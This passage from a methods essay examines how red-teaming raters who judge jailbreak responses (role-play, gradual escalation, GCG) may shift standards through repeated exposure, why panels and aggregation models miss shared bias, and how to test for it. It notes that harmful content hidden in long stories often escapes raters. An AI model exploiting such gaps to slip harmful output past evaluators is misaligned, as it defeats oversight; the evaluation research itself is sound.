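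Results from the twelve novices who had the feedback block first suggest that raters may carry a bias from one attack style to another. Only 20% of the last 240 cells in that block were blasts. In the next block, half the cells were blasts again, but the participants received no feedback. Their criterion averaged 0.89, meaning they were very reluctant to call a cell a blast, and it did not recover over 120 cells. A rater with a d′ of 2 who carried the same criterion from a style that rarely works to one that often does would miss about 46% of the harmful responses. The bias would then appear in a style the rater had barely seen, so the same rater's judgments of an unfamiliar style are not necessarily an unbiased baseline.

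*How one block of trials influences the next* describes a similar pattern in a large online experiment with images of skin lesions. Feedback made participants more reluctant to report a rare target, and the reluctance persisted into the next block. Without feedback, participants tended to widen their definition of the target, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Knowing how rare the target is may have the same effect as feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which novices and experts learned the rate of blast cells before each block and became more reluctant to report rare ones, without any feedback on individual answers. This seems to conflict with the dot experiment in which a warning did not prevent people from widening their definition of blue. However, those participants learned only that blue dots would become less common, whereas the blast-cell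 participants learned the actual rate. The tasks also differ, because experts can establish whether a cell is a blast, while people may reasonably disagree about whether a borderline dot is blue.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that widening is most reliable when people have no feedback, do not know the rate and have no clear standard to apply. The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues nearly met the last condition because its instructions did not define "harmful", so widening would be most plausible in a project like that. When Wan labelled GCG attacks after her pilot, by contrast, she had a written criterion and probably expected most attacks to fail. She would therefore risk overlooking a rare success, although written rules may also keep any shift small, as in the blood-cell experiment without feedback.

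### How reliable is the widening effect?

The evidence is less uniform than the original seven experiments suggest. A 2021 study replicated the dot result, but Levari co-wrote both that study and the original. Results for more complicated images have been mixed.

In a 2022 experiment by Devine and colleagues, 419 young women judged 800 images of women's bodies as overweight or not. For some of them, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%, and these women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that re-runs published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and found a much smaller effect in the same direction (0.53 instead of 3.85), which was not statistically significant.

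Clearer Thinking attributes the failed replication to its design. The researchers set the boundary between "thin" and "overweight" so low that the bodies people found ambiguous were in the "overweight" group, which supplied only 6% of the later images. The replication therefore had little chance of detecting a modest effect, and Clearer Thinking does not treat the failure as strong evidence against widening.

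This explains only part of the discrepancy. The original experiment had the same flaw and still found a large effect. The replication's 95% interval ran from −0.38 to 1.43, and the original's from 3.10 to 4.61, so even the smaller sample should have detected an effect of the original size. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the statistical model assumed that body size affected everyone's judgments equally and that this effect changed over time in the same way for everyone. The original estimate may also have been too high. An evaluation team should not use the effect size from one of these experiments to correct attack success rates.

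Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is universal. They point to research in which changing the share of thin bodies did not affect young men's judgments of male bodies, although the title of that study reports an effect for muscular bodies. They also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through training. In a later test, the network recognised every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one, so the rare category had narrowed instead of widening.

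The simulation is weak evidence about human raters. The network learned from correct labels, much as people learn from feedback, and people given feedback also favour the common category. The simulation does show that learning to minimise errors can produce the low-prevalence pattern without fatigue or boredom.

### Repetition might dull the reaction

The experiments above don't rule out habituation, because none of them measured how strongly people reacted to what they read. The psychologist Daniel Effron uses the term "moral repetition effect" for the idea that a misdeed seems less unethical when people have encountered it before. A related idea is that people become desensitised to hate speech, reacting less strongly to slurs and threats as they see more of them. Either effect would make raters more lenient if they label responses partly by how bad those responses feel.

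How far this applies depends on what is repeated. A hundred requests for the same bomb recipe repeat the wrongdoing itself, while a hundred role-play attacks repeat only the form as the harm changes from burglary to fraud to poisoning. Repeated wrongdoing should make raters lenient towards that type of harm even when the attack style is new. A true exposure effect would require the familiar style itself to change their judgment, perhaps because the retired burglar has come to seem harmless.

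A rule that asks whether the response gives usable steps should leave less room for dulled reactions than one that asks how offensive it is, because the steps are the same however bored the rater is. Ratings of hate speech and insults should therefore be more vulnerable to this bias than ratings of technical instructions. The students who read roughly 80 unethical proposals did not become more lenient, which is some evidence against a strong effect. But the proposals varied and the session was short, so the result is weak evidence about how six weeks of reading violent threats would affect a rater.

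### Practice could make raters better

Exposure could also improve judgment. A newcomer may miss the useful paragraph in the burglar's story because the rest reads like fiction. Someone who has seen many such attacks knows that the instructions often come after a page of scene-setting. The hit rate would rise without more false alarms, so d′ would increase. The reported attack success rate could then change even if the model stayed the same, because raters had become better at finding harmful content.

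The blood-cell experiment shows how quickly people can learn from feedback. Novices saw twelve labelled examples, then practised on easy images and later on harder ones. Each stage continued until they had at least 16 of their last 20 answers correct, which every participant achieved, though some may have done so by luck. Accuracy fell to 68% in the main experiment, which included the hardest images. Feedback made little difference at that point, as accuracy was 68.6% with it and 66.8% without it.

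Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on emails of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, and tested them before and after training on sets with 20% phishing. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that the frequency of phishing in training affected response bias, which is how readily people call an email phishing. Detailed feedback, rather than a bare "right" or "wrong", improved sensitivity, which is how well people tell phishing from ordinary email. Seeing more attacks in training may therefore change response bias, while an explanation of what to look for improves sensitivity.

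Other evidence casts doubt on whether experience is enough. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports that trial-by-trial feedback reduced bias in 518 adults but did not improve their sensitivity. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that experienced security professionals failed to detect rare fake identity documents. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes a randomized trial of more than 19,500 hospital employees in which phishing training reduced failures by only 1.7%.

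Phishing is also an imperfect parallel. An employee has to decide whether an email is an attack, while a rater usually knows that the prompt is an attack and has to decide whether the response is harmful. Skill at spotting the trick helps if it leads the rater to the right paragraph of the response. It could also make ratings less accurate if the rater starts to treat a familiar trick as evidence that the attack worked.

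### Where the predictions conflict

The predictions conflict most when a patch makes harmful responses rare. Raters might then widen their definition of harm and rate more severely, but the low-prevalence effect and dulled reactions both predict more lenient ratings. Leniency should be more likely if raters get feedback or know the attack success rate, and severity should be more likely if the definition of harm is vague. Opposing shifts could also cancel out, so that the measured attack success rate is unbiased even though raters miss hidden instructions and flag harmless banter.

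The explanations are easier to tell apart when the success rate is steady. Dulled reactions would still make raters more lenient as exposure increased, but widening predicts no change. If the success rate rises, both predict leniency, so observing it would not reveal the cause. Raters who received feedback might instead become more severe, because they would learn to expect harmful responses. These effects of the success rate could extend to other attack styles, since raters apply the same idea of harm to all of them.

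| Mechanism | Predicted direction | When it should appear | Sensitivity or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening of a rare category | More severe as harmful responses become rare; more lenient as they become common | No feedback, unknown success rate, vague definition of harm | Criterion |
| Low-prevalence effect | More lenient, with more missed harmful responses | Harmful responses are rare and raters know it or receive feedback; long replies that require searching | Mainly criterion; sensitivity may also fall if raters stop reading early |
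| Contrast between items | More lenient after flagrant responses, more severe after harmless ones | Blocks or runs of similar responses | Criterion, shifting from item to item; this lowers measured sensitivity |
| Moral repetition and desensitisation | More lenient | The same kind of wrongdoing recurs and labels depend on the rater's reaction | Criterion |
| Learning from repeated attacks | Fewer misses and false alarms | Attacks share a recognisable structure and raters get examples or detailed feedback | Sensitivity rises |

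## Why removing individual raters leaves a shared bias in place

Evaluators who distrust a result often recompute the attack success rate without each rater in turn, then drop any rater whose removal changes it a lot. This works when only one rater is biased, but it does little when the whole panel has read the same three hundred role-play attacks and shifted in the same direction, because the remaining raters have the same bias.

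Nobody has shown that red-teaming raters shift together, so the figures for attack raters below are invented. The argument is arithmetic and applies to a shared bias from any cause.

### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = item harmfulness + the rater's severity + exposure effect + noise

With yes-or-no labels, the first three parts add up to the chance that a rater calls a response harmful, and noise is the random difference between that chance and the label. The average label over many responses is the reported attack success rate. The model is unreliable near 0% and 100%, because a rater can't report a rate below 0% or above 100%, but it is good enough for rates in between.

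Averaging over a panel reduces noise and partly cancels differences in severity between raters. The exposure effect has a part that all raters share and a part that varies between raters. Removing a rater changes the panel's average severity, its noise and the average of the varying part, but the shared part stays in the average because it is in every remaining rating.

An evaluator can't detect a shared bias from the ratings alone. Raters who all understate the harm of every response by 8 points produce the same ratings as unbiased raters judging responses that are 8 points less harmful. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs information from outside the panel, such as reference labels or ratings from people with less exposure to the attack style.

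### Dropping the worst rater

Suppose ten raters label the same responses, of which 30% are truly harmful. Nine raters report 22%, understating the rate by 8 points, and the tenth reports 10%, understating it by 20. The panel's average is 20.8%. Dropping the tenth rater raises the average to 22%, still 8 points below the true rate, and dropping any of the others lowers it to 20.7%.

An evaluator could truthfully write that removing any one rater changes the result by no more than 1.2 points. The jackknife, a standard method for turning these recomputed results into a margin of error, gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 24%, but the true rate is well outside that range.

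The leave-one-rater-out analysis looks reassuring because it compares raters only with each other. Dropping a rater changes the average by:

(panel average − that rater's average) / (number of raters − 1)

Dropping the tenth rater raises the panel's average by (20.8 − 10) / 9, or 1.2 percentage points. The true rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the change would be the same whether the true rate were 22% or 60%. If the other nine raters had been accurate, the panel would have reported 28%, and dropping the tenth would have corrected it to the true rate of 30%.

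Removing an outlier can also make the result worse. Suppose nine exposed raters report 22% and a newcomer reports the correct 30%. The panel's average is 22.8%, and the newcomer is the outlier. Dropping the newcomer moves the average to 22%, further from the correct figure. Using the median instead would not help, because it is 22% with or without the newcomer.

A similar pattern appears in real data from automated judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation that kept each model's error rates but made the errors independent, the vote was right about 94% of the time. When Kohli removed each judge in turn, no single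 model explained this roughly 22-point gap. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Many projects take a majority vote on each response instead of averaging. If five raters make independent errors and each has a 0.80 chance of catching a harmful response, the chance that at least three of them catch it is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

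If exposure has cut each rater's chance of catching such a response to 0.45, the same calculation gives 0.41, so the majority does worse than a single rater. Adding raters with the same bias lowers the majority's chance further, to about 0.16 for a panel of 101.

A fall to 0.45 would be extreme as an average over all harmful responses, but it is more plausible for the well-disguised ones. The lenient rater from the first section has a hit rate of 0.69. If all harmful responses were equally difficult, a majority of five such raters would catch 82% of them. But the same average hit rate could arise if 60% of the harmful responses were blatant and each rater caught 95% of those, while the other 40% hid the harm in a long story, like the burglar's paragraph about the lock, and each rater caught 30% of those. The majority would then catch nearly all the blatant responses but only 16% of the hidden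 ones. Overall, it would catch 66%, slightly less than the 69% a single rater would catch.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of fallible problem-solvers, gives the general rule that as a panel grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, adding more raters with the same exposure would not recover the 40% of harmful responses that are hidden in stories.

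Under the same rule, a shared bias does little damage when each rater is still likely to judge the response correctly. If exposure cut the hit rate from 0.95 to 0.85 on every harmful response, a majority of five would still catch 97% of them, down from almost 100%, while the average of the raters' individual hit rates would fall by the full 10 points. Majority voting fails to protect against the bias on borderline and disguised responses, where a shift in standards is most likely to change the label.

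*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) provides some human evidence for this limit. People marked objects in remotely sensed images. In some groups, members worked independently and took a majority vote, while in others one person marked the image and colleagues checked it in sequence. Voting produced fewer false detections but did not reduce the number of missed objects. The researchers think this is probably because whole groups miss objects hidden by shading, low contrast or similar-looking surroundings. Those misses come from the difficulty of the images rather than repeated exposure, but a majority vote fails to correct shared misses from either cause.

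### Why agreement checks and aggregation models miss it

Suppose two raters judge 100 responses, of which 30 are harmful. Both miss the same eight harmful responses, which are disguised, and judge the rest correctly. Their kappa is 1, and both report an attack success rate of 22%, when the true rate is 30%. If one rater started to catch the disguised responses, agreement would fall, and the panel would look less reliable even though that rater had become more accurate.

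In Kohli's data, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Reviewers usually don't recheck items on which a panel agrees, so they can miss these shared errors.

More elaborate methods estimate which raters to trust. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) explains when this can work. A teenager and a protective parent will rate films by different standards, but each will be consistent, so a researcher can estimate and correct both biases. When raters share a bias, however, combining their labels can amplify it.

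The best-known method of this kind is the Dawid–Skene model. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) describes the model as giving each worker a table of error probabilities and estimating these together with the true labels. It alternates between estimating the labels from the workers' answers, with more weight on workers who have low estimated error rates, and re-estimating each worker's error rates from those labels. A related model, GLAD, also allows for the difficulty of each item. Both models assume that workers' errors are independent after accounting for the true label, the worker and, in GLAD, the item's difficulty.

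If nine exposed raters all miss the same eight harmful responses out of 100, and a newcomer judges all 100 correctly, the nine outvote the newcomer. The estimated labels then count 78 responses as harmless when only 70 are. Because the newcomer called eight of those 78 harmful, the newcomer appears to have a false-alarm rate of about 10% while the nine appear perfect, so the next round gives the newcomer even less weight.

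Kohli tested methods for combining judges' votes on four datasets. Neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting the judges by their measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even though the accuracy weights were calculated from the correct answers. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, at 70.7% against 72.0%. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than plain voting on another.

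Ueda and colleagues' method gives less weight to the answers of people who label a lot. This could help with an exposure effect, because the busiest raters are usually the most exposed. On two of four public datasets, busier workers were less accurate (correlations of about −0.38), and the new weights helped when each item had few labels. With two labels per item on one of these datasets, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.9%. But the busy workers there included apparent spammers who answered at random, so the result is not evidence of an exposure effect. Reweighting also requires some raters who are free of the bias. If every rater's standards have already shifted, changing their weights does not remove the error they share.

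### Bias and lost precision

Shared working conditions can shift the average rating. They can also make the ratings less independent, which leaves the average more uncertain than it would be with the same number of independent raters. Adding raters does not remove the shift, and if their ratings are correlated, it may reduce the uncertainty very little.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish bias in individual raters from bias that raters share. They discuss the ratings developers use to train models, in which a person picks the better of two responses. They suggest that raters under prolonged distress may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation, and that raters with the same employer, schedule and disturbing material may shift together. This is a hypothesis, as the paper contains no measurements of raters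 and its numbers are illustrations.

Suppose that a fraction f of the ratings come from people in the shifted state, and that this state changes the chance of choosing a given response by δ. The average then moves by:

mean shift = f × δ

If a share f of ratings comes from raters whose scores have shifted by δ, the average moves by f × δ, regardless of the number of raters. For example, if 20% of ratings shift by 15 points, the average moves by 3 points. In attack judging, f could be the share of labels made after heavy exposure, and δ the resulting change in the chance of calling a response harmful. If δ is −8 points, the reported rate of harmful responses falls by 4 points if half the labels come after heavy exposure and by 8 if all of them do.

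Lost precision has a separate formula, called the design effect, from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each team or other cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike ratings are within a cluster than between clusters. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent raters. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. If all 1,000 belonged to a single cluster, they would be equivalent to about ten, which matches the figure in *Odds Law* for a panel of that size. The value of 0.1 is a guess because nobody has measured ρ among these raters.

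The table applies these numbers to a true attack success rate of 30%, with each rater labelling one response. The intervals allow for the design effect.

| Bias | Correlation within clusters | Equivalent independent raters | Expected result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| None | 0.1 | 48 | 30% | 17% to 43% |
| −8 points | 0 | 1,000 | 22% | 19% to 25% |
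| −8 points | 0.1 | 48 | 22% | 10% to 34% |

A biased panel of independent raters is the most misleading of these cases because its interval is narrow and excludes the true rate. Correlation between raters widens the interval but doesn't change the expected result.

A low ρ is also weak evidence that a panel is unbiased. If every team has read the same attacks and shifted by the same 8 points, the shift creates no difference between teams, so it adds nothing to ρ and is hard to detect from the ratings. If only two of five teams had seen the attack style, the shift would appear as a gap between them and the other three.

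The "two effective votes" in Kohli's title come from a closely related formula. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this isn't evidence that people share less bias than models. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled labels of 100 people, which removes any correlation between particular raters. The remaining correlation comes from some items being harder than others. The reference label was also the majority view of the same 100 people, so an error made by most of them would have counted as correct.

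Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out a related problem with models trained on human ratings. Developers often test such a model on ratings they set aside, but if those come from the same raters, the test will not reveal the raters' bias. An automated judge of attacks could therefore pass validation by reproducing the standard of a panel that had grown lenient towards role-play.

### Including the shared bias in the model

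An evaluator can instead treat shared bias as one possible explanation for the raters' agreement. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quality-control method that does this. For each label, the method tracks the joint probability that the label is correct and that a shared bias is active. It then chooses whether to accept the label, ask another judge to inspect it, get a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

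In an example with invented numbers, a judge supports a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a bias towards the label is active, a judge supports it 73% of the time even when it is wrong. Before any inspections, there is a 60% chance that the label is correct and a 30% chance that the bias is active. Seven of ten judges then support the label. Ignoring the bias gives a 99% chance that the label is correct. Including the bias in the calculation gives only 77%, because a wrong label with an active bias would have produced the same pattern of support. If more inspections gave 73% support, the chance would level off near 78%.

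Yang and colleagues prove both results in general form. When the bias is stronger than the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, a method that assumes independence assigns increasing confidence to a wrong label. When a wrong label gets exactly as much support under the bias as a correct label gets without it, repeated inspections can't distinguish the two. They found something close to this in language models' judgments on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where later judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5%.

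The remedy is to get evidence that the bias does not affect in the same way. In one test, the initial label correctly rejected a false claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, but the researchers had given the reviewing models a background text with the wrong date. Both the inspecting model and the relabelling model followed the text. The method still estimated only a 0.756 probability that the new, wrong label was correct, so it sent the claim to an arbitrator. This third model, which had not seen the text, looked up the evidence itself and restored the right answer. For role-play attacks, the equivalent would be an expert who has not spent the month reading them.

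The evidence for JABER is limited. Most tests used synthetic data, and the main test with real judgments used language models to judge 40 factual claims. In that test, JABER produced no wrong final labels and a version that ignored shared bias produced one, but simpler methods also produced none. JABER also requires an estimate of how strongly each bias affects each kind of check. Yang and colleagues estimated this from a separate set of 16 claims with known answers, and a red-teaming project would need reference labels to do the same.

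### When removing raters does work

Removing every exposed rater can eliminate the bias if unexposed raters have judged comparable responses. Suppose exposed raters report 22% and several newcomers, judging a random sample of the same responses, report 30%. Using only the newcomers' ratings instead of the exposed group's raises the result by 8 points. If the newcomers had judged an easier set or a different month's attacks, the gap could have come from differences in the responses instead.

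The newcomers must also be otherwise comparable to the exposed raters. They might be more severe by temperament or have less training. They might also raise more false alarms because they have had less practice, in which case the exposed raters' 22% could be closer to the truth. Comparing the two groups shows that they differ, but we need reference labels to decide which is right.

Removing only the most heavily exposed raters may not reduce the bias much. For one of the two people who judged 1,000 uses of "rather than", any change in standards happened within about the first 200 items. If an exposure effect levels off that early, dropping everyone who has judged more than 600 attacks still leaves raters who have judged 300 and have the same bias.

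Removing raters also reduces precision. Suppose exposed raters supply 1,000 labels and unbiased newcomers supply 400, all independent. The standard error is about 1.4 points for the exposed raters and 2.3 for the newcomers. If the exposed raters' bias is 8 points, the newcomers' labels alone are clearly better. But if it is less than about 2 points, the exposed raters' result would typically be closer to the truth, because their smaller random error more than makes up for the bias.

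### Effects on comparisons between models

A constant bias matters less when the aim is to compare two models. If their true attack success rates are 30% and 20%, and equally exposed raters understate both by 8 points, the reported rates are 22% and 12%, still 10 points apart. But the bias changes the ratio, making the second model's rate look 45% lower than the first's when it is actually a third lower.

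Even the difference is only roughly safe, because errors depend on how many responses are harmful. When the same hit rate and false-alarm rate apply to both models, the reported difference is:

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

For the rater in the first section, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.8 points before exposure and 6.2 after the shift towards leniency. Exposure changes this measured difference by only 0.6 points, although it changes the separate rates by much more.

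A shared bias doesn't cancel out of a comparison between models when raters have had more exposure to the attacks before judging one model than before judging the other. Suppose that two releases both have a true rate of 30%. Fresh raters judge the first and report 30%. They then read hundreds of similar attacks before judging the second, and report 22%. The developer sees an 8-point improvement that did not happen. If the second release were actually worse, with a true rate of 35%, the same 8-point error would produce a reported rate of 27%, and the release would still appear safer. Projects that re-run old jailbreaks on each new release risk this error whenever they keep the same raters. If exposure made raters more severe, the error would go the other way and could hide a real improvement.

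Dropping one rater at a time would not expose the false improvement, because every rater who judged both releases would show the same 8-point fall. That consistency would usually count as strong evidence that the second release was safer.

Checking raters' overall accuracy may not reveal a shared bias either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, yet reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 on the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The paper recommends reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method. If human raters have worked through several releases, evaluators would also need to measure these error rates at the time the raters judged each model, because a check at the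 start of the project can't detect a later shift.

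## Designing a test for bias from repeated exposure

A direct test of the exposure effect needs two groups of raters who start out alike, work on different attack styles for a few weeks, and judge comparable responses before and after. The steps below are in the order a project would carry them out. All figures for attack raters are invented.

Testing a single group before and after is easier, but it can't show what caused a change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues, then in 174 or 175 others, and then in the original 30 again. The ten psychologists and communication experts went from 2.06 techniques per text to 2.29, while the other fifteen went from 2.68 to 2.51, so the overall average hardly moved. There were no reference labels, so nobody can tell which set of answers was more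 accurate. All 25 also did the same work and attended a question session after the first round, so the changes could have come from the labelling, the session or the few weeks that passed.

### Define the attack styles before looking at labels

The first step is to write a definition of each attack style, such as role-play or gradual escalation. Two people then classify the attacks from the prompts alone. If they could see the labels, they might put doubtful cases wherever they made the results look neater. Some attacks mix styles, such as a burglar story that unfolds over eight increasingly specific turns. It is simplest to leave these out of the experiment but log them as exposure to both styles.

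Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* recommends writing a specification for any red-teaming test, listing the types of attack, the minimum number of items of each type, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring rules. The chapter measures difficulty by how hard an attack is for a model to resist, but the difficulty that matters in this experiment is how hard the response is for a person to judge. A strong attack can produce a response that is obviously harmful and therefore easy to judge.

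### Log each rater's exposure

The project can calculate each rater's exposure from a log that records every item in order. Many projects keep too little information for this. *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, the dataset behind the tweet study by Beck and colleagues, records the rater, the tweet, its number within the batch, the questionnaire layout, the last question answered and the total time. It doesn't record the time spent on each tweet, so it can't show whether raters sped up. It also records whether raters found the task boring or repetitive, which is easy to ask and might help explain a change.

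| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Rater, cohort and starting date | Cohorts may differ in severity from the start |
| Response, attack style, type of harm and model version | Gives the exposure count and shows whether the responses themselves changed |
| Time opened and time submitted | Shows the order of work, breaks and speed |
| Guideline version | A new rule can change labels overnight |
| Feedback, meetings and any success rates that raters learned | Each can shift a rater's standard |
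| Attacks the rater wrote, or read outside the rating tool | Adds experience that the labels do not show |
| Last item completed | Shows who quit and when |

### Build matched anchor items

Each anchor item consists of a prompt, a model's response and a reference label. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes the judge who labels responses in practice from the success criterion, which it describes as something like an expert ruling on whether a response breaks the written policy. Experts should set the reference labels by making such rulings before the experiment begins. They should not have spent the previous month reading the same attacks, or the labels may contain the bias the experiment is meant to detect.

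Suppose each round uses 20 anchors in style A (role-play) and 20 in style B (gradual escalation), and 12 of each 20 are harmful. The harmless ones make it possible to measure false alarms. Some anchors should be borderline, because a modest shift in standards won't change the label of an obvious case. But a set of only borderline responses would exaggerate the effect on a real attack success rate, so the set should also include ordinary ones.

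The second round needs new anchors that match those in the first. For one pair, the project could put the same burglary request to a model in two stories, one about the retired burglar and one about a locksmith in a film script. It would choose two replies in which the useful paragraph has about the same length, level of detail and position on the page. It would then run a pilot, with raters who take no further part, to check that they call the two replies harmful about equally often.

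The A and B anchors should also cover the same harms. If all the role-play anchors concern burglary and all the escalation anchors concern fraud, a rater who has grown used to reading about burglary will seem to have grown lenient towards role-play.

### Assign exposure at random

After the first round of anchors, a computer assigns each rater to 300 attacks in style A or 300 in style B. It can pair raters with similar severity and then split each pair at random, which keeps the groups balanced when there are few raters. If raters discuss cases within teams, the project should assign whole teams to one style, because a rater exposed to role-play may pass on a new standard to teammates.

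Everything except the attack style should be the same for both groups, including the types of harm, the length of the responses, the feedback, the timetable and especially the share of harmful responses. If half the role-play attacks succeed but only 6% of the escalation attacks do, the groups may diverge because harmful responses are rare for one of them, as in the experiments with dots and blood cells.

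Each rater should see the items in a separate random order. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied people who all scored machine translations in the same order. In one person's scores, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging 15 people's scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because everyone had seen the same sequence. Separate orders turn this shared bias into noise, which averaging reduces.

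### Measure before and after

The second round takes place after the raters finish their 300 attacks. In both rounds, the project should scatter the anchors among ordinary items so that raters do not know which labels it will examine. The table shows the share of anchors that each group calls harmful.

| Anchors | Group exposed to A | Group exposed to B | Style-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
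| Style A | 60% → 50% (−10) | 60% → 58% (−2) | −10 − (−2) = −8 |
| Style B | 60% → 57% (−3) | 60% → 51% (−9) | −9 − (−3) = −6 |

Both groups became more lenient towards both styles, but each changed most on the style it had been reading. Role-play labels fell by 10 points in the group that read 300 role-play attacks and by 2 points in the group that read style B instead. The difference of 8 points is specific to role-play. The same calculation gives 6 points for style B. The remaining 2 points for role-play and 3 points for style B are general drift.

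General drift means any change that does not depend on having read that particular style, such as the effect of fatigue, a change in the weather or three weeks of reading about crime. The reading is also a form of repeated exposure, but to harmful material in general. To separate its effect from the others, the project would need a third group that spends the three weeks on unrelated labelling. Without that group, the project could overlook a large effect of exposure. If reading either style made raters 10 points more lenient towards everything, both groups would fall by 10 on both sets of anchors and the style-specific effects would be zero.

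The −8 is therefore the right figure for judging whether repeating one style is harmful, while the full −10 measures how far the reported success rate of role-play has moved.

If every rater reads 300 attacks before judging the second set of anchors, the test also can't show when the change happens. After reading 1,000 uses of "rather than" themselves, Zamaraeva and colleagues propose varying how many examples a person sees before the scored ones. Some raters could judge the second set of anchors after 50 attacks, others after 150 and the rest after 300. If nearly all the change happens by 50, rotating raters after 200 attacks would do little to prevent it.

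### Fix the analysis in advance

The same table gives three different estimates for role-play. Comparing the exposed group with its own earlier labels gives −10, and comparing the two groups gives −8. Comparing the exposed group's change on A anchors with its change on B anchors gives −7. The last figure is the least reliable estimate of a style effect, because A anchors might have more borderline cases than B anchors. An analyst who chose among these estimates after seeing the results could pick the most convenient one.

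The project should record its main comparison before the second round, along with the rule for excluding raters and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The test should be two-sided because the psychology experiments give reasons to expect either leniency or severity. A good model is the work of Zamaraeva and colleagues, who put several of their predictions in a public code repository before running the tests and described other analyses as exploratory.

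The number of raters also has to be settled at this stage. Suppose the project wants to detect a difference between 60% harmful labels in one group and 52% in the other. If every judgment were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.52, n is about 600.

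Judgments by the same rater are not independent, because a severe rater is severe on every anchor. With 20 anchors per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This raises the requirement to about 1,170 judgments, or 59 raters, in each group. The 0.05 is a guess, and an estimate from a pilot should replace it.

That is more people than most projects employ as raters, and smaller effects need far more. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, about the size of the fall in hate-speech labels over fifty tweets, would take about 413 raters per group. Adding anchors has diminishing returns, and with 100 per rater instead of 20, the 8-point comparison still needs 36 raters per group. Anchors also count as exposure, so a "group exposed to B" that had already judged 100 role-play anchors would be a poor comparison.

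The calculation uses only final-round scores. First-round scores can reduce the number of raters needed, because they show how severe each rater was at the start. Subtracting them from the final-round scores barely reduces the number here, because it adds the first round's random error to the final round's. Adjusting for them in a regression works better. If raters' severity is otherwise stable, the two scores should correlate at about 0.51, and the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.51², giving about 44 raters per group.

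Most of the extra work is judging the anchors. If the 300 attacks are part of the project's normal workload, the anchors add 9,440 judgments, because 118 raters each judge 80 of them over the two rounds.

### Moved criterion or lost sensitivity

The fall from 60% to 50% could mean that raters now want more evidence of harm, or that they have become worse at finding it. We can distinguish these by using the reference labels to calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion). In the invented figures below, 12 of the 20 anchors are harmful, so the share labelled harmful is 0.6 × hit rate + 0.4 × false-alarm rate.

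| Raters on A anchors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 60% |
| After: criterion moved | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 50% |
| After: harm goes unnoticed | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 50% |
| After: sensitivity lost | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.16 | 59% |

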